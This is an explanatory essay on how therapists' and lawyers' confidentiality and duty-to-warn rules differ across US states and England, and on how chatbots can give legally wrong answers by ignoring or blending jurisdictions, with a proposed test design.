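# Do chatbots notice which state's or country's rules apply? Professional confidentiality and reporting duties

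## Professional secrets, their exceptions, and why the place matters

Confidentiality is a professional's duty not to reveal what a client or patient has told them. Therapists, doctors and lawyers all have this duty, with exceptions that often cover cases in which silence could leave someone hurt. Legislatures, courts and licensing boards set these exceptions, which vary by jurisdiction (the state, province or country whose rules govern a case). If a therapist hears a patient threaten someone, some US states require the therapist to act, while others allow it but don't require it. The correct answer to a question such as "do I have to warn the victim?" therefore depends on the jurisdiction, and anyone who answers it, including a chatbot, needs to know which place's rules apply.

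### Confidentiality and privilege

Privilege, a rule of evidence that keeps certain communications out of court, is narrower than confidentiality. Under Washington Courts' *Rules of Professional Conduct (RPC)*, privilege applies in proceedings where someone may call a lawyer as a witness or demand evidence about a client. The confidentiality rule applies in other situations and covers all information relating to the representation, whatever its source. *§ 38.02 Professional Responsibility Distinguished* notes that privilege covers only communications. If a client's neighbour tells the lawyer something that bears on the case, the lawyer has to keep it secret, but it isn't privileged because it never passed between lawyer and client.

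In some federal courts, a therapist can have a duty to warn the target of a threat and still be barred from testifying about it. In *United States v. Steven Gene Chase* (2003), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that privilege precluded a psychiatrist's trial testimony about threats Chase had made against FBI agents during therapy. Other federal courts disagree. The concurring opinion cites a Tenth Circuit decision under which a psychotherapist may testify about a threat if it was serious enough, so whether a therapist can testify against a patient depends partly on which court hears the case.

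### Must, may and must not

Outside the courtroom, disclosure can be mandatory, permissive (the professional may reveal the information but need not) or prohibited. In a training exercise by the law firm McGuireWoods, a client plans to expose a public health hazard at his former employer, then changes his mind for fear of retribution. His lawyer must decide whether to disclose the hazard anyway. The firm answers that the lawyer probably may not.

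The phrase "no duty to disclose" is ambiguous and does not name a fourth class. It can mean that the professional is free to choose, or that the law has made no exception, in which case the ordinary duty of confidentiality still applies and a well-meant warning may breach it. *Status of the Psychiatric Duty to Protect, Circa 2006*, a survey of US state law by Soulier and colleagues, reports that a court found a psychiatrist who had issued a warning liable for breach of confidentiality.

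The same warning from a therapist can be mandatory in one state and optional in the next. The duty to warn or protect goes back to *Tarasoff*, a 1976 California decision, and state laws have since diverged. *The Tarasoff Rule*, an article on this variation, lists 34 states in which therapists must warn or protect, ten states and the District of Columbia in which they may, and six with no guidance from statute or case law. Ohio requires therapists to act, while neighbouring West Virginia only permits it; Tennessee also requires it, but Arkansas, across the Mississippi, has no guidance. Such lists go out of date, and they involve judgment. *The Tarasoff Rule* classes New York as permissive, but the National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL) reports that a law of January 2013 made the duty mandatory there. *Warning of Potential Violence*, which takes the New York change into account, counts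 only 29 mandatory states and 16 permissive ones. One amended statute cannot explain that difference, so the compilers must have sorted several states differently.

Knowing which state's rules apply may not be enough. NCSL notes that Arizona, Delaware and Illinois impose different duties on different professions. States also differ on child abuse reporting, not just on threats, according to the UT Austin Counseling and Mental Health Center's guidance on treating clients across state lines.

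### Where a duty comes from, and which source prevails

A professional's duty can come from a statute, a court decision, the rules of the body that licenses the profession, or a professional association's code for its members. These sources do not carry equal weight. A valid statute overrides an earlier court decision on the point it covers, which is why therapists lobbied for statutes after *Tarasoff*. Soulier and colleagues count 37 states that had passed one. Some of these statutes set out what clinicians may do, and others what they must do. Licensing boards get their powers from statutes, so they cannot use those powers to contradict one. For lawyers, the state's highest court usually adopts the conduct rules.

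An association's code carries the least legal force. The ABA Model Rules, the American Bar Association's template for lawyers' conduct, bind no one until a state adopts its own version. Similarly, under a December 2024 draft of the revised psychologists' code by the American Psychological Association (2024), the association's ethics committee can enforce the standards, as can other bodies that adopt them. A code can therefore be binding law in a state where the licensing board has adopted it, but only a condition of association membership in another state.

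When a professional code conflicts with the law, the code does not excuse the professional from the law. The American Psychological Association's *Ethical Principles of Psychologists and Code of Conduct* (2002) devotes a separate standard to such conflicts. Rule 1.6(b)(6) of the American Bar Association's model rules lets a lawyer reveal client information "to comply with other law or a court order". This exception only lifts the bar on disclosure. Any obligation to disclose comes from the other law, so someone who reads the conduct rule alone can mistake a required disclosure for an optional one.

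HIPAA, the US federal health privacy law, permits a therapist to disclose patient information in good faith to avert a serious threat. It does not require the therapist to warn anyone, and state law may still forbid the warning, because HIPAA leaves stricter state privacy rules in force. State rules are often stricter, according to *Mental Health Practitioners*, a guide from the insurer The Doctors Company.

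### Whose rules govern a video session

Suppose a psychologist licensed and working in Ohio sees a client in West Virginia by video. During the session, the client threatens to kill a former business partner. Which state's rules apply could depend on where the psychologist is licensed, where the client is, and which court later hears the case.

This example assumes that both states belong to PSYPACT, an agreement under which psychologists licensed in one member state may treat clients in others by video (the text is in West Virginia's *WV Code §30-21A*). Ohio is the "home state", and West Virginia is the "receiving state" because the client is physically there. If a psychologist is licensed in several member states, her home state is the one she is physically in during the session, so it can change when she travels. She has to attest that she knows and will follow the legal requirements of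 both states. Ohio keeps authority over her licence and applies its own law when it disciplines her for conduct in the session. West Virginia can limit or revoke her permission to treat people there. If the business partner's family sues, the court will use its own rules to choose which state's law applies to the claim. If the psychologist has to testify, that court's rules on privilege also become relevant.

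*The Tarasoff Rule* classifies Ohio as requiring her to act and West Virginia as allowing it, so a warning can satisfy both states' rules. If the client had been in a state that makes no exception for threats, one state's rules could have required her to warn while the other's treated the warning as a breach of confidentiality.

A client may also log in from somewhere other than home, such as a hotel. *Navigating Interjurisdictional Practice*, from ASPPB, the association of psychology licensing boards, warns that a psychologist who works across state lines may answer to several regulators at once, and lists checking the client's physical location at each session among the duties that practitioners overlook. California requires therapists regulated by its Board of Behavioral Sciences to ask for the client's present address at the start of every telehealth session and record it, according to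 CAMFT, the California Association of Marriage and Family Therapists. CAMFT also found an online therapy platform whose consent form required patients to agree that therapy takes place where the therapist is. However, the California board advises, in guidance reproduced in *Can I provide telehealth services across state lines*, that several states consider a client located there to be under their jurisdiction.

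Lawyers have a written rule for choosing which place's rules apply, but it varies by state, so using it can require already knowing which state's version applies. ABA Journal's *Choice-of-law questions for state ethics rules examined in new ABA opinion* sets out the ABA version, Model Rule 8.5. A matter before a tribunal falls under the rules of the place where the tribunal sits. Other conduct falls under the rules of the place where the lawyer acted, or of the place where the conduct has its "predominant effect" if that is elsewhere. A lawyer who reasonably but wrongly judges where the main effect will fall is protected from discipline. Many states have adopted this rule and others have varied it, according to The Law for Lawyers Today's *ABA opinion simplifies choice of law rules through various scenarios* (2023). Massachusetts' *Rules of Professional Conduct Rule 8.5* starts from the lawyer's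 principal office instead of the place of the conduct. The D.C. Bar's version is based first on where the lawyer is licensed, and a lawyer licensed only in the District follows the District's rules. Joseph Hollander's *New Authority ABA Formal Opinion 504 Rule 8.5 Choice of Law* notes that Kansas leaves the whole question to the commentary on its rule, while neighbouring Missouri uses the ABA text word for word.

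### The chatbot and the company behind it

A chatbot that answers questions about these duties is not itself a licensed professional, and what its operator does about a dangerous user is a separate matter. Cheon, Joo and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* that AI companies have no professional duty of confidentiality. They use the term "proactive referral" for a company's decision to notify the police of a private conversation without a request from the state. They say US law permits this in emergencies but does not require it, although companies must report child sexual abuse material that they discover. In September 2026 Florida authorities arrested a woman after Anthropic alerted them that she had told its chatbot, Claude, she would attack a sheriff's office. In June 2025 OpenAI suspended a user's account over conversations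 about gun violence but did not tell the police, and the following February the user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. Anat Lior, a legal scholar at Drexel University, argues that AI companies should have a narrow duty to warn, modelled on the therapist's. A New York law forbids chatbots to claim a professional relationship with a child, as Engadget's *New York governor signs AI chatbot child safety law* reports. None of this determines what a therapist in Ohio must do, so a chatbot that replies to her with its operator's referral policy has not answered her question.

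### Why a chatbot can know the law and still be wrong

When a question names no place, an answer amounts to a bet on where the asker is. A simple mixture makes this explicit:

P(answer | question) = Σⱼ P(j | question) × P(answer | question, j)

Here *j* runs over the possible places. The first factor is the probability that the question concerns place *j*, judged from its wording alone. The second is the probability that the chatbot gives a given answer if it assumes the question concerns *j*.

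Suppose 100 therapists ask a chatbot whether they have to warn the target of a threat. The right answer is "must" for 60 of them, "may" for 30 and "no duty" for 10. The chatbot knows every place's law perfectly but not where each therapist is, so the second factor is 1 for the right answer in each place and 0 for the others, and the probabilities of the three answers are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If the chatbot always gives the most common answer, "must", it is wrong for 40 of the 100. If it varies its answers in those same proportions, it is right with probability 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.46 and wrong for 54 on average. Learning each therapist's location would help because all the weight would then move to one *j*, but more legal knowledge would not.

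The 40 errors have different consequences. The thirty therapists under "may" lose a choice the law gave them, while the ten under "no duty" may issue a warning that no exception protects. The chatbot's weights may also differ from the real shares of askers. If it leaned towards a "may" state because more had been written about that state, it would be wrong for 70 of the 100. Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, found that the language of a question is one factor associated with the country a chatbot assumes. The numbers in the toy case are invented, and the formula is an illustration, not a finding about what happens inside a language model.

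A chatbot can do more than silently guess which place's rules apply. Wang and Suresh mention asking for clarification, comparing countries, explaining in general terms and answering for one jurisdiction. It helps to divide answers for one jurisdiction by whether they name it, and to add another category, the blended answer, which merges rules from different places into one or presents one place's rule as if it applied everywhere.

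| Response | What the therapist receives | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for the place | A question about where she and the patient are | Delays the answer |
| State an assumption | Ohio's rule, labelled as Ohio's | No use to someone elsewhere, who can at least see why |
| Compare places | Several states' rules, each under its name | Long, and a rule can end up under the wrong name |
| Stay general | A note that duties vary, with advice to check | True, but leaves the question open |
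| Silently assume | Ohio's rule, with no state named | Wrong for others, who get no sign of it |
| Blend | One rule assembled from several states, or one state's rule given as national | May be the law nowhere |

Wang and Suresh recommend that chatbots ask for the missing location or state the scope of the answer. An answer that assumes the wrong location can be legally wrong for the reader even if the chatbot states the assumption, but stating it lets the reader catch the error.

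A blended answer is harder to catch because each part of it may be correct somewhere. Soulier and colleagues found that some states' statutes apply to imminent danger and others to serious danger, and that some require a threat against an identifiable victim while others are more open-ended. A chatbot that combined these conditions into one rule and required them all would describe a narrower duty than many states impose, and a therapist who relied on it might stay silent when the law required her to act. This risk exists even when a chatbot has learned the underlying rules. In *CrossLex* (2026), a test on Chinese, Californian and German law in general, leading models scored close to the maximum when comparing the three systems, yet often attached a legal conclusion to the wrong one.

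## A therapist hears a threat against someone

Suppose a patient tells his therapist that he will kill his former partner, and names her. In California, the therapist must take steps to protect her, and the legally safest course is to contact both her and the police. In Texas, the therapist may call the police but cannot legally call her without the patient's written consent.

In a variation of this case, the patient is angry about the break-up and talks about killing but doesn't threaten anyone in particular, although a careful therapist would worry about the former partner. In California the therapist is generally not liable for staying silent, but in Washington State she may be, because her duty there extends to victims she could have foreseen.

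### Tarasoff, from warning to protecting

The US law on such threats goes back to a killing in Berkeley, California. In August 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, an outpatient at the university's hospital, told his psychologist, Lawrence Moore, that he would kill a young woman when she came home from a summer in Brazil. He did not name her, but she could easily be identified as Tatiana Tarasoff. Moore and two colleagues decided that Poddar should be committed for observation, and Moore wrote to the campus police for help. Officers detained Poddar, thought he was rational and released him when he promised to stay away from her. The hospital's director of psychiatry then asked the police to return Moore's letter, told staff to destroy the copies and Moore's notes, and ordered that nobody try to confine Poddar. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents. Poddar persuaded her brother to share an apartment with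 him near her home, and in October, shortly after her return, he killed her.

This account comes from her parents' lawsuit. The trial court dismissed the suit, ruling that they would have no claim even if all of it were true. The state's Supreme Court therefore had to decide only whether the law recognised such a claim, and it never found that Moore or his colleagues had been negligent.

In *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (1974), the California Supreme Court held that a therapist who determined, or should have determined, that a warning was essential to avert danger had a duty to give it. The court then reheard the case and replaced that opinion. Under *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (1976), a therapist who determines, or by the standards of the profession should determine, that a patient presents a serious danger of violence to someone must use reasonable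 care to protect the intended victim. Depending on the case, that may mean warning the victim, telling someone likely to pass the warning on, notifying the police or taking other steps. Seligman (1977), in *Untangling Tarasoff*, called this a more flexible duty.

This flexibility means a therapist may be able to protect the former partner without telling her anything, for example by getting the patient into hospital. But the therapist can also make a disclosure that turns out not to be enough. Moore had notified the police, and the court still let the parents argue that he should have warned their daughter, since he knew that Poddar was free and dangerous.

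Under an old common law rule, people usually have no duty to control what others do or to warn those whom others endanger. The rule makes an exception for someone with a special relationship to the dangerous person or the victim. The court held that a therapist's relationship with a patient met this exception, even though Tarasoff had never been a patient herself. Courts elsewhere had already held doctors liable for failing to warn a patient's family about a contagious disease.

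The American Psychiatric Association and other professional bodies objected that therapists cannot reliably predict violence and are wrong more often than right. The court replied that it asked only for ordinary professional skill, so a wrong prediction would not by itself be negligence. It accepted that some warnings would be unnecessary and called this "a reasonable price to pay for the lives of possible victims". It also pointed out that Poddar's therapists had allegedly predicted correctly, and that the complaint concerned what they did next.

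Justice Mosk agreed with the result for that last reason alone. He would have limited the duty to dangers a therapist had recognised, because he did not believe the profession had a reliable standard for predicting violence. He also doubted that therapists should have to do more than notify the police.

The defendants also argued that patients will not speak openly if their therapist might repeat what they say. The court conceded that therapy encourages patients to voice threats and that they carry out few of them. So even as it created the duty, it told therapists not to reveal threats routinely. A disclosure has to be necessary to avert danger, and the therapist has to make it discreetly, protecting as much of the patient's privacy as she can.

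### California narrows its own rule

The California legislature has since limited when anyone can sue over this duty. *Cal. Civil Code § 43.92* limits therapists' liability but doesn't tell them what to do. A therapist is not liable for failing to predict a patient's violence, or for failing to protect people from it, unless the patient has communicated "a serious threat of physical violence against a reasonably identifiable victim or victims". This partly matches Mosk's position, since a therapist who merely should have foreseen the danger is no longer liable. *CACI No. 503A. Psychotherapist’s Duty to Protect Intended Victim From Patient’s Threat*, a jury instruction from the Judicial Council of California, requires the person who sues to prove such a threat.

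When the patient names his former partner, the therapist loses this protection from liability. She can regain it by making reasonable efforts to communicate the threat to both the former partner and a law enforcement agency. She may instead protect the former partner in another way, but a jury may then have to decide whether she took reasonable care.

The legislature took some time to make this choice clear. *Tarasoff* had treated a warning as one possible step among several, but the 1985 statute referred to a duty to "warn and protect" and described only one way to meet it. According to *Back to the Past in California*, the statute was meant to make warning just one route to immunity; the paper's subtitle calls what followed a temporary retreat to a duty to warn. The California Board of Psychology's *SB 1134 (Yee)* (2012) describes how later amendments corrected this. A 2006 amendment implied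 that therapists could take other reasonable actions, and another, in force since January 2013, removed the word "warn" from the name of the duty. The legislature added that only the name had changed. A chatbot that tells a Californian therapist about her "duty to warn" is therefore using a name that the state deliberately dropped.

Two further rules are easy to miss when reading section 43.92 alone. One is that a therapist who hears of a threat from someone other than the patient cannot assume that the statute protects her if she stays silent. The section refers to a threat that "the patient has communicated", and a trial court took this to mean that only the patient's own words to the therapist count. The California Court of Appeal rejected that reading as too narrow in *Ewing v. Goldstein* (2004).

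The other rule is a separate duty to report to the police. CAMFT's *Your Duty to Report Serious Threats of Violence* explains that two provisions of the state's Welfare and Institutions Code together create it. When a patient communicates a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim, a licensed psychotherapist has to report the patient's identity to local police within 24 hours. So a therapist who protects the former partner by some other means still has to contact the police.

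If the patient names nobody, the answer depends on whether the therapist can tell whom he means. The claim in Tarasoff went ahead even though, in the court's account, Poddar had not named her. Lior writes that he had. A patient who says he will kill "the woman who left me in March" has threatened an identifiable person, but if he only talks about killing in general, the shield still applies, even if his former partner is the most likely victim.

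California law may still allow the therapist to disclose the threat. Cheon and colleagues cite another section of the Civil Code, 56.10(c)(19), which covers a psychotherapist's disclosures to prevent a serious and imminent threat. It applies when the victim is reasonably foreseeable, a looser condition than the one in section 43.92. A single change in the facts can turn a required step into an optional one within the same state.

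### Texas allows a call to the police but not to the victim

In August 1988 a Texas psychiatrist, Renu Thapar, wrote in her notes that her patient Freddy Ray Lilly "feels like killing" his stepfather, Henry Zezulka, but that he had decided not to do it. Lilly had a history of paranoid beliefs about Zezulka. He spent seven days in hospital and went home, and within a month he shot Zezulka dead. Thapar had warned neither the family nor the police. Lyndall Zezulka, the victim's wife and the patient's mother, sued Thapar.

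In *Thapar v. Zezulka* (1999), the Texas Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the psychiatrist, Thapar. It relied on a confidentiality statute that Texas had passed in 1979, three years after *Tarasoff*, and did not say that California had weighed safety and secrecy wrongly. The statute prohibited therapists from disclosing what patients said unless a listed exception applied. No exception covered disclosure to people whom a patient had threatened, so Thapar could not have a duty to warn the family.

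The statute did allow disclosure to the police, but it did not require it, and the court refused to turn the legislature's permission into an obligation. The court also worried that a therapist could be sued by the patient for disclosing a threat that proved idle, or by the victim's family for keeping quiet about a real one. The statute did not protect therapists who disclosed in good faith.

The rule is now in section 611.004 of the Texas *Health and Safety Code*. It lets a professional tell medical, mental health or law enforcement personnel if she determines that the patient will probably cause imminent physical injury to himself or others, or faces a probable and immediate mental or emotional injury. Potential victims are still not on the list, but the therapist may tell the former partner if the patient consents in writing, and she could ask him to. If she discloses information in breach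 of the chapter, the patient can sue for damages.

Under Texas law, the former partner might still be warned. People who receive confidential information under the statute may pass it on if that is consistent with the purpose for which they received it. Police officers who are told of a threat so that they can prevent an injury could presumably warn the person at risk. But that would be their decision, and the therapist could not make sure they did it.

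The word "imminent" also limits the permission. Poddar said in August that he would kill Tarasoff when she returned from Brazil, and he killed her in late October. A Texas therapist who heard the same threat would have to decide whether a killing planned for weeks later was imminent. If she decided it was not, this part of the exception would not let her call even the police.

Texas restricts whom a therapist may tell about the danger, but unlike California, it does not restrict which victims count. Its exception refers to injury to "others" and does not require that anyone be identifiable. A therapist may therefore still call the police when a patient threatens nobody in particular but seems about to hurt someone.

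Texas therapists who call the police about a threat have had stronger legal protection since September 2021, when an amendment to the state's statute took effect. The amendment added mental health personnel to the people therapists may tell, and it states that no exception to confidentiality creates a duty to disclose. It also bars civil, criminal and administrative claims against therapists who disclose in accordance with the exception, and requires courts to dismiss such claims permanently. The court's 1999 remark in *Thapar* that therapists disclose threats "at their peril" therefore no longer describes Texas law on calls to the police. A chatbot that relies on *Thapar* and misses the amendment would be right that therapists have no duty to disclose, but it would overstate the risk of calling the police and might deter a therapist from a lawful disclosure.

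A bill introduced in the Texas Legislature in 2019 would have permitted disclosure to anyone reasonably able to prevent the threat, including its target. The current law has no such wording. Like the current law, the bill would have allowed disclosure without requiring it.

The immunity may not protect some therapists who treat patients by video. It covers people authorised to practise medicine in any state, and people whom Texas has licensed or certified to treat mental conditions. The duty of confidentiality also binds anyone whom the patient reasonably believes to be such a person. On the wording alone, a psychologist licensed only in Ohio who treats a Texan by video might have the same duty of confidentiality as a Texas therapist, without the same immunity if she called the police.

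### Washington protects victims whom nobody named

In July 2010 Jan DeMeerleer killed Rebecca Schiering, who had just ended their relationship, and her nine-year-old son Philip. He tried to kill her older son, Brian Winkler, and then killed himself. He had been an outpatient of the psychiatrist Howard Ashby for nine years and had described suicidal and homicidal thoughts. In 2005 he had waited with two loaded guns for people who had vandalised his truck. His mother had told Ashby that his thoughts had moved from suicide to homicide, but DeMeerleer had never named Schiering or her children as people he might hurt. At his last appointment, in April, Ashby recorded suicidal thoughts that DeMeerleer said he would not act on, continued his medication and took no further action.

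In *Volk v. DeMeerleer* (2016), the Washington Supreme Court held that Ashby, a psychiatrist, had a duty to act with reasonable care to protect his patient's foreseeable victims. It left a jury to decide whether Schiering and her sons were foreseeable victims. As in *Tarasoff*, the court allowed the claim to go ahead but did not decide whether the psychiatrist had been negligent. It dismissed a separate claim for medical malpractice because only a patient can bring one in Washington.

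The alleged failure in this case was mainly inadequate assessment and follow-up, rather than a failure to warn. The family's expert, the forensic psychiatrist James Knoll, said that Ashby had relied on DeMeerleer's own reports instead of inquiring into his suicidal thoughts. In Knoll's opinion, a proper assessment might have revealed the danger to others, and Ashby should have scheduled follow-up appointments. Under the court's ruling, the standards of the profession determine what reasonable care involves. A therapist who asks a chatbot whom she has to call may therefore have a duty to find out more from the patient first.

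The Washington State Legislature's *RCW 71.05.120* applies when a patient has communicated "an actual threat of physical violence against a reasonably identifiable victim or ...". A therapist meets the duty by making reasonable efforts to tell the victim and the police. This is very close to California's rule, and Ashby relied on it, but it belongs to the chapter on involuntary commitment. Physicians Insurance's *Guidance on New Duty to Warn or Protect Standards* (2017), written with the state's medical and hospital associations, advises that outside commitment proceedings the duty now extends to foreseeable victims. Washington therefore has two tests, and a therapist needs to know the setting as well as the state. A chatbot could quote the current statute accurately and still mislead a therapist in private practice.

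The decision was unpopular with clinicians and their lawyers. *Mental Health Professionals Now Subject to Expanding Tort Liability* (2017), a post on the state bar's blog, NWSidebar, warned of lasting harm to the profession. The state hospital association, WSHA, complained that the ruling left providers unsure of their duty and unsuccessfully pressed the legislature to act. *Court Expands Tarasoff Duties in Washington State*, in Psychiatric News, noted that the ruling applied only to clinicians in Washington, though other states could adopt it.

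### England leaves more to the doctor's judgment

English law has no close equivalent of *Tarasoff*. In the leading case, W v Egdell (Court of Appeal, reported 1990), a patient sued a psychiatrist for disclosing information, not for withholding it. W was in a secure hospital after killing five people. His lawyers asked Dr Egdell for a report to support his case for a move towards release, but Egdell concluded that he was still dangerous. The lawyers withdrew the application, and Egdell sent the report to the hospital against W's wishes. W's claim for breach of confidence failed because the court judged that the public interest in safety outweighed his interest in confidentiality.

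The judges held that Egdell was entitled to disclose the report, but they did not hold that a victim could have sued him for withholding it. W had threatened no particular person, so the justification did not depend on a named victim. The General Medical Council, which regulates doctors in the United Kingdom, similarly advises in its confidentiality guidance that disclosure without consent can be justified if silence may expose others to death or serious harm. A doctor who hears the threat against the former partner has to weigh the danger against the patient's interest and the public's interest in confidential care, whereas in Texas a list of permitted recipients fixes the answer in advance.

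### What "therapists have a duty to warn" gets wrong

The differences between the three US states go beyond "must" and "may".

| State | Must, may or must not | Who must be told | Which victims count | What protects the therapist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Must protect; a warning is one way to do it | Police, within 24 hours; the victim too, if the therapist wants the statutory protection | Reasonably identifiable, whether or not the patient names them | Reasonable efforts to tell both the victim and the police |
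| Texas | May tell listed personnel; must not tell the victim without the patient's written consent | Nobody; medical, mental health and law enforcement personnel may be told | Anyone at risk of imminent physical injury | Immunity for permitted disclosures; no duty to warn, so no liability for failing to |
| Washington, outside commitment cases | Must use reasonable care to protect | Depends on the case | Foreseeable, even if the patient threatens nobody in particular | Care that meets professional standards |

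The sentence "therapists have a duty to warn" is most harmful in Texas, where therapists have no such duty. A therapist who acts on it by phoning the former partner makes a disclosure that the court in *Thapar* said the law prohibited. The 2021 immunity will not protect her, because it covers only disclosures to the listed recipients. The patient loses his privacy and can sue, and he may well stop treatment when he most needs it.

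In California the same sentence is nearly right, so its faults are harder to notice. A therapist who follows it may phone the former partner and do nothing else. She would then miss the 24-hour deadline for reporting the threat to the police and would not qualify for statutory protection. She may also never learn of other ways to keep the former partner safe.

In Washington, when a patient has threatened nobody in particular, the risk is that the therapist does too little. If she is told only that she has a duty to warn, she could easily conclude that she has nothing to do, because there is nobody obvious to warn. A better answer would tell her to ask the patient more questions and schedule an earlier appointment. Missing this step can lead to a death, while an unlawful disclosure usually does less harm.

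A chatbot that is unsure of the state should not lean towards warning by default, as the Texas rule shows. A therapist there who fears for the former partner can call the police with full immunity. Calling the former partner directly is faster and more certain, but it makes the therapist liable. A chatbot can point her to the lawful call just by asking where she practises.

The general version of the rule predates chatbots. *Tarasoff* is so well known that many therapists outside California take it for a national standard. *Forensic Violations and Therapeutic Shortcomings in the Use of AI Chatbots* (2026), an editorial in a forensic psychiatry journal, criticises chatbots that falsely promise users confidentiality. In passing, it describes the informed consent process at the start of therapy and lists homicidal intent among the circumstances in which confidentiality "must be broken". It doesn't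 specify a state, and the phrase is wrong as a description of Texas law. A model that learned from specialist texts like this one could repeat the error.

### Do mandatory duties save lives?

The California Supreme Court weighed the harm a warning might do to the patient against the danger to the victim, and called the harm to the patient "uncertain and conjectural". The benefit of a warning was also uncertain. A warning can give the victim time to hide or the police time to intervene, but the duty to warn may also lead patients to conceal violent thoughts or avoid therapy, and therapists who fear a lawsuit may turn away patients who look dangerous. If enough people go untreated as a result, the duty could lead to some killings.

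The economist Griffin Edwards tried to measure the net effect of state duty-to-warn rules in "Doing Their Duty," a 2014 article in the Journal of Law and Economics. He used the fact that states had adopted their rules at different times and in different forms. His fixed-effects model compared changes within each state, removing permanent differences between states and shared trends. He estimated that mandatory duties to warn raised homicides by about 5 percent.

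This is evidence that a stricter duty is not necessarily safer, but it is not conclusive. The study was not a randomised experiment, and states that adopted a mandatory duty may have been changing in other ways at the same time. The result also depends on which states are counted as having a mandatory duty, and published lists disagree.

The size of the estimate is also a difficulty, because most killers are not therapy patients who would have confided their plans. Suppose, for illustration, that people whose treatment the duty could affect commit one homicide in five. They would have to kill 25 percent more often to raise the total by 5 percent, or 50 percent more often if they commit one in ten. Effects of that size are possible, but showing them would require direct evidence that patients avoid treatment or therapists refuse to provide it, which homicide totals don't measure.

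Any deterrent effect depends partly on what patients believe the law requires. A man in Texas might ask a chatbot whether his therapist has to report his violent thoughts and be told, wrongly, that all therapists do. He could then keep quiet in therapy because of a duty that Texas has expressly rejected, and no one would gain the protection of a mandatory rule.

### What a test of chatbots has to measure

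The statutes and cases establish what a correct answer contains. Neither they nor research on what AI companies do about dangerous users shows how often chatbots give one. Cheon and colleagues had three evaluators check 27 public documents from six US companies against criteria for notifying the police. They found that no company disclosed the specific factual thresholds for that decision or said whether it would tell the user afterwards.

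The study's criteria show how one state's law can shape a general standard. Cheon and colleagues drew on three sets of rules: HIPAA, the federal law on stored communications, and California's rules for psychotherapists. Only California's rules required an identifiable target, so the researchers made this a condition that companies should normally meet, with narrow exceptions disclosed in advance. If they had used Texas's rules for therapists instead, they might not have included the condition at all.

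A test of chatbots on this duty could use the two versions of the case from the beginning and vary only the state. Suppose it asks whether the therapist can be liable for doing nothing. These are the right answers:

| | Patient threatens a named former partner | Patient threatens nobody in particular, but she is foreseeable |
|---|---|---|
| California | Yes | Generally no |
| Texas | No | No |
| Washington, outside commitment cases | Yes | Yes |

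A chatbot that always answers "yes" gets three of the six right. One that applies a textbook version of *Tarasoff* in every state, with a duty only towards identifiable victims, answers "yes" three times in the first column and "no" three times in the second, and gets four right. A score of 67 percent could therefore come from a chatbot that applies some of each state's law correctly or from one that blends the states' laws into a single rule.

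The pattern of answers separates these explanations better than the total does. A chatbot that follows the state's law should change its answer between the two versions in California and keep it the same in Texas and Washington. The test should then include a question about whom the therapist may tell, because a therapist who hears only that Texas imposes no duty could still make the prohibited call. Repeating the test without naming a state would show whether the chatbot asks for one. A benchmark with one national answer key could not detect any of this, since it would mark the same response right in every state.

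## A lawyer learns that a client plans harm

In the witness case, a lawyer is handling the sale of a client's house when the client tells her that on Tuesday he will break the legs of a woman who is due to testify against his brother. The lawyer believes him. In the fraud case, a client has been selling shares in a gold mine, using documents that his lawyer drafted in good faith. The lawyer has just discovered that the mine does not exist. Some investors have already paid, and the rest will hand over their savings on Friday.

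In New Jersey the lawyer must report both plans, the threat against the witness and the fraud, if she cannot talk the clients out of them. In California she may reveal the threat but must keep the fraud secret. In Illinois she must reveal the threat and may reveal the fraud. The ABA Model Rules make both disclosures optional, so a lawyer in any of these states who relied on them would get at least one case wrong.

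### What the Model Rules permit

Model Rule 1.6 starts from a prohibition. A lawyer must not reveal information relating to the representation unless the client gives informed consent, the work itself implies permission, or an exception in paragraph (b) applies. The ABA lists seven exceptions, three of which concern harm to other people:

- (b)(1) covers disclosure to prevent "reasonably certain death or substantial bodily harm".
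- (b)(2) covers disclosure to stop the client from committing a crime or fraud that is reasonably certain to cause someone substantial financial injury, if the client has used or is using the lawyer's services for it.
- (b)(3) covers disclosure to prevent, reduce or repair such an injury after the client has committed the crime or fraud, again only if he used the lawyer's services.

The other four let a lawyer get advice about her own compliance, defend herself in a dispute, obey other law or a court order, and check for conflicts of interest when she changes firms.

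The witness case falls under (b)(1), which requires neither a crime nor any link to the lawyer's work. The fraud case falls under (b)(2) for Friday's investors and (b)(3) for those who have already paid. Both (b)(2) and (b)(3) apply only because the client used documents that the lawyer drafted. If another firm had drafted them and the client had only told her about the fraud, she would have to keep it secret.

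All seven exceptions begin with "may". According to the introduction to the rules, this leaves the decision to the lawyer's professional judgment, and nobody should discipline her for either choice. A lawyer who stays silent while her client attacks the witness has not broken Rule 1.6. If she speaks, she may reveal only what she reasonably believes is necessary to prevent the harm.

A lawyer can meet the "reasonably certain" condition without knowing that harm will occur. Under the official comment on the rule, harm is reasonably certain if it is imminent, or if there is a present and substantial threat that someone will suffer it later unless the lawyer acts. The Oregon State Bar quotes the comment's example of a client who has accidentally discharged toxic waste into a town's water supply. The lawyer may tell the authorities if there is a substantial risk that someone who drinks the water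 will contract a life-threatening disease, even though she can't know who will fall ill or when.

The ABA's earlier text covered only imminent harm. FindLaw's *Debate over an ABA legal ethics rule underscores lawyers competing obligations*, written in the week the text changed, describes a hypothetical lawyer whose client has spilled plutonium and will do nothing about it. Under the old text, she had to keep quiet because the deaths could be years away. Flatt (2020), in *Disclosing the Danger*, goes much further and argues that many states' versions of the rule could permit or even require lawyers to disclose clients' greenhouse gas emissions. He acknowledges that no state supreme court had applied the rules this way.

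The lawyer also needs grounds for believing that disclosure is necessary. Bassingthwaighte writes in *The Interplay Between the Duty to Maintain Client Confidences and Courthouse Security* that a generalised discomfort about a client is not enough. The lawyer in the witness case has much more, because her client has told her the victim, the method and the day.

### When another rule turns "may" into "must"

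A lawyer can follow Rule 1.6 and still break another of the Model Rules. Suppose the lawyer in the witness case is defending the client at a trial where the woman is due to testify against him. Model Rule 3.3 then applies. A lawyer who knows that someone intends criminal conduct related to a case in which she represents a client must take reasonable remedial measures, including telling the court if necessary. This duty overrides Rule 1.6. She can try to dissuade the client first, but if that fails, she must take further steps.

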